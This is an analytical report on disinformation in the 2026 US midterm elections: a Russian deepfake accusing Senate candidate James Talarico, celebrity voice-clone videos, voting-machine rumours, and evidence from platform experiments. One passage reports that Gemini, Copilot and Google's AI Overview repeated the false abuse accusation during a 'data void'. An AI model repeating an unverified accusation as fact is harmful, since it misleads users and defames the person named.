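On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a man claiming to be a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him at a San Antonio school in 2012. The accusation was false, but Talarico had taught at that school from 2011 to 2013, which made the story easier to believe. Lead Stories telephoned the real former pupil whose name the account had used (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). He said that he was not the man in the video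 and that Talarico had never abused him. He thought someone had used pictures and posts from his Facebook account to make the video.

The fullest description of how the video spread comes from a commentator's newsletter and should be treated with some caution. In *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, Shalev (2026) reported that someone had created the account in September and waited a month before posting the video. Fifteen bots then shared it at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. This matches how Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that Clemson researchers studied, used influencers.

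Reports of the video's view count differ, possibly because the reporters checked at different times. Shalev reported more than 500,000 views by October 21, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms* reported more than 850,000 in the first day. NBC News reported more than 1.3 million for one post, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, including repeat views by the same person and views by bots, so the number of voters who saw the video was probably well below any of these totals.

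X suspended the account after about a day. Lead Stories had saved a copy of the post shortly before noon, Texas time, on October 21. X also removed the other early posts containing the video and suspended the users who had posted them. But copies were still online on October 27, some with hundreds of shares, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by MPR News. The main reports on the case do not describe how Facebook, TikTok or YouTube handled copies, so X's speed cannot be compared with theirs.

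Outside researchers quickly traced the video to Russia. On October 21 Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed it with high confidence to Storm-1516. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared Storm-1516's earlier work. In 2024 Storm-1516 had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. The Russian embassy did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment and has denied interfering in past American elections.

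The evidence that AI made the video is strong but not conclusive. Lead Stories ran the post's two clips through a detection tool, which scored them 99.1 and 99.8 per cent likely to be AI-generated. These scores are the tool's own estimates and do not measure how often it is right. The man's lips also did not fully match the sound, and his body stayed unusually still. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, judged the video likely to be AI-generated.

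CISA did not respond to AP's questions about the videos, although in 2024 it had helped expose the fake Georgia voting video within a day. In 2026 the clearest public warning based on intelligence came from two Democrats in Congress, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes. They told Politico about a classified report that Russia was using AI to discredit candidates and undermine trust in the election. According to Meduza, intelligence agencies had found no proven Russian attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks. Because the warning came from two Democrats rather than from the agencies, voters had more reason to suspect a partisan motive.

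The false story also spread beyond social media. The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did the AI Overview above Google's search results. The pages that the AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation. A careful answer would have been that the accusation came from an unverified video and that no reliable source supported it.

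Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, used to direct the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the intelligence office that the Trump administration scaled back in 2025. She blames a "data void", a period when people are searching for a new claim but journalists have not yet published anything reliable about it. A chatbot that searches the web during those hours may find little except the false story. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this without deliberately targeting chatbots. Google and Microsoft, which had both announced election safeguards in September, did not respond to NewsGuard.

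The number of people who asked a chatbot about the accusation is unknown. In a Pew Research Center survey published on October 23, only 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AI Overview could reach more people because it appears in ordinary searches without anyone choosing to use it.

Storm-1516 probably also made a video aimed at Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and attributed invented allegations to a woman who had interned for him. Farid called it a "fairly low-tech fake", and a version without AI might have worked nearly as well.

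The Talarico case is poor evidence about Meta's decision to end fact-checking, since the video first spread on X, which never had such a programme. It is better evidence about enforcement at X and the loss of federal help. X acted only after the post had collected more than half a million views, and the campaign behind the video continued after the suspensions. In an interview that Jackson and Hendrix published on December 6, Linvill said the campaign had released new stories the week before.

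### Celebrity deepfakes and inflated view counts

Another Russian network, Matryoshka, had been active on X for weeks before the Talarico video. In early September Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The network also put the logos of real news outlets on its videos.

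Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, counted sixteen celebrity videos by September 17 and described one in which the operators combined real footage of the actress Sarah Jessica Parker with a clone of her voice and CNN's logo. In that video, she appeared to tell Democrats not to vote. After the journalist Brandy Zadrozny exposed the campaign, fake clips appeared in which she seemed to retract her reporting.

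Many of these posts showed tens or hundreds of thousands of views, but Bloomberg found that fake engagement had inflated the figures. A video could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then none at all, with almost no likes or reposts. When people share a post with each other, its views usually decline gradually. If even one in a thousand of 200,000 real viewers had liked a video, it would have had 200 likes. The sudden stop and the missing likes suggest that software produced most of the views.

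The celebrity videos received wide news coverage, but there is little sign that many voters saw them on X. Some people probably first heard of them from reports debunking them. Unlike the celebrity videos, the Talarico video spread through real users with large followings, although its view count may also include views from bots.

### Rumours about voting machines

Many of the false claims came from Americans and started with something that had happened. In late October, Facebook users claimed that touchscreen voting machines were changing Democratic votes to Republican ones. Constan (2026), in *Dispelling Unfounded Claims About Voting Machine Issues*, found no evidence that anyone had rigged the machines to do this. A poorly calibrated screen can register a touch in slightly the wrong place and select the wrong name, and voters also make mistakes. Either way, voters can correct the choice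 on the screen, and nearly everywhere they can check a paper ballot before it is counted.

The counties with the most reports used the ExpressVote, a device that typically prints a paper record of the voter's choices for review. Election officials said they had received no more complaints than in past years, despite the attention on social media, according to AP's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026). This is one of the few comparisons with earlier elections available for 2026. If the officials are right, the machines were no less reliable than before, and the extra attention came from posts about them. The comparison does not show how many people believed the posts.

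This rumour is a better test of Meta's fact-checking decision than the Talarico video. Constan wrote for FactCheck.org, which had been one of Meta's American fact-checking partners since 2016. Under the old programme, FactCheck.org could have had the Facebook posts labelled and demoted by rating them false. In 2026 its article had no such effect, and it is not known whether community notes appeared on the posts in time.

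On November 3, a ballot scanner failed in Westchester County, New York. AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) reported that people online soon claimed Democrats or their allies were using such failures to suppress Republican votes, though there was no sign that anyone had planned the fault. AP's *US Midterm Polls* (2026) reported that fake claims about ballots circulated the same day. Supporters of both parties therefore spread rumours about voting equipment within about a week of each other.

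The scanner had failed, so posts reporting the failure were accurate, but the motive people attributed to it was false. Most platform rules on voter interference do not cover that kind of speculation. No platform appears to have published how quickly it responded to such posts on election day.

### How much AI mattered

Most early assessments after the vote judged AI's effect to be small, including Javaid's assessment of the $187 million of AI-generated ads. Republican groups ran most of these ads, and their party lost heavily. The ads were not enough to win the election, but Republicans might have lost by more or less without them.

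Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), the radio version of the same reporting, added that data gathered during this campaign would help target future ads to very specific audiences. The strategists expect AI to matter more later, but some people in their business have an interest in selling the technology.

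*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises the evidence researchers presented at a Georgetown University meeting days before the election. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined conversations with Grok and ChatGPT and found that between 5 and 18 per cent of questions were political. Most people wanted facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer asked whom to vote for.

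Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots and Google's AI Overviews on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Some models declined to answer. The answers given were generally right about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If eight per cent of American adults, about 21 million people, had each asked one such question, between one and two million would have received a wrong answer. Some of those errors would have been harmless, but others could have kept someone from casting a valid vote.

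Election officials' main concerns about AI were inaccurate AI-generated information about elections and the loss of public trust, according to survey data that Lia Merivaki of Washington State University presented. Officials regard trust as their most valuable asset. Persuading people who have stopped believing corrections takes much longer than correcting a wrong polling address, which an official can do in minutes.

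The available evidence shows a few well-documented foreign fakes, heavy use of AI in ads, and familiar rumours about voting machines and ballots that did not depend on AI. It does not show a wave of AI fakes that changed the result. The heavy Republican losses may have made the rumours matter less than in 2020, when close results in a few states gave people more reason to dispute small numbers of ballots.

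### Why the effect of weaker protections is hard to isolate

To show that weaker protections caused harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the platforms had kept them. Meta ended fact-checking for the whole United States at once, so no group of American users still had it for comparison. Comparing 2024 with 2026 does not solve this, because a presidential election differs from a midterm and much else had changed. Meta had resumed recommending political posts, X had begun to write community notes with AI, and federal agencies had stopped much of their work on foreign influence.

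Brazil offers a possible comparison. It votes in the same years as the American midterms, and Meta kept its fact-checkers there. If Meta published the share of views that went to false election posts in both countries, researchers could calculate:

effect = (US 2026 − US 2022) − (Brazil 2026 − Brazil 2022)

If the share rose from 2 to 3 per cent in the United States and from 2 to 2.4 per cent in Brazil, the American rise would be 0.6 percentage points larger. That difference would measure the effect of ending fact-checking only if the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. This is doubtful, because Brazil was electing a president and its courts police false election claims much more actively than American courts do. Meta has not published the actual figures.

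Meta could have produced much better evidence by continuing to show fact-checks to a random 1 per cent of American users. Technology companies often test product changes this way. Comparing that group with everyone else would have shown whether the fact-checks changed what people shared or believed, though not how fact-checking affected the platform as a whole.

### Experiments from the 2020 election

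The best experiments on these questions date from the 2020 presidential campaign, when Meta worked with outside academics. Researchers changed the Facebook or Instagram feeds of randomly selected volunteers, or paid them to stay off the apps, and surveyed participants about politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) changed the order of posts in people's feeds and, in another experiment, removed reshared posts. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off the platforms (2024) and removed political ads from feeds (2025).

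| What the researchers changed | Participants | Length | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the newest posts first | About 23,400 on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram | Three months | People spent less time on the apps and saw more political and untrustworthy content; no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| Removed reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months | People saw less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news; no detectable change in polarisation |
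| Cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | No measurable change in political attitudes or belief in false claims |
| Paid people to deactivate their accounts | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks | Less political participation, mostly online; no significant change in polarisation or belief that the election was legitimate |
| Removed political ads | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | Six weeks | No detectable change in knowledge, turnout or views of the candidates |

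The experiment that showed people the newest posts first is the most relevant to weaker protections. It raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds, yet people's measured attitudes hardly changed. The ad experiment helps explain why so much spending can have so little effect. Most presidential ads went to people who already supported the party that paid for them, and many were fundraising appeals.

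These results make it unlikely that a modest rise in false content changed many people's votes in 2026, but they cannot rule out small effects. In a simple experiment with two groups of 10,000 people, the margin of error on the difference in how they vote is about 1.4 percentage points, and a smaller change could decide a close Senate race.

The experiments also took place while Facebook's emergency measures were limiting false claims. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which Guess and colleagues had used for comparison. Their criticism is also evidence that the measures worked, at least in changing what people saw. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion Facebook posts reshared between July 2020 and February 2021 and similarly found that the reach of misinformation fell dramatically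 when moderation around the election was strictest. Moderation was not randomly assigned, so other events could have contributed to the fall.

Another limitation was that Meta's staff handled the raw data, although the academics took no money from the company and controlled what they published. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, called it "independence by permission". Meta has not announced a similar study of the 2026 election.

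Changing the feeds of a few thousand people also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged, so their friends, local reporters and candidates still see the ordinary version. When a company drops a protection for everyone, a false story can reach journalists and force a campaign to respond, even if few voters believe it. A survey of voters' attitudes would not have recorded that Talarico's campaign had to answer the fake video two weeks before the vote, or that the former pupil had to tell reporters he had never made the accusation.
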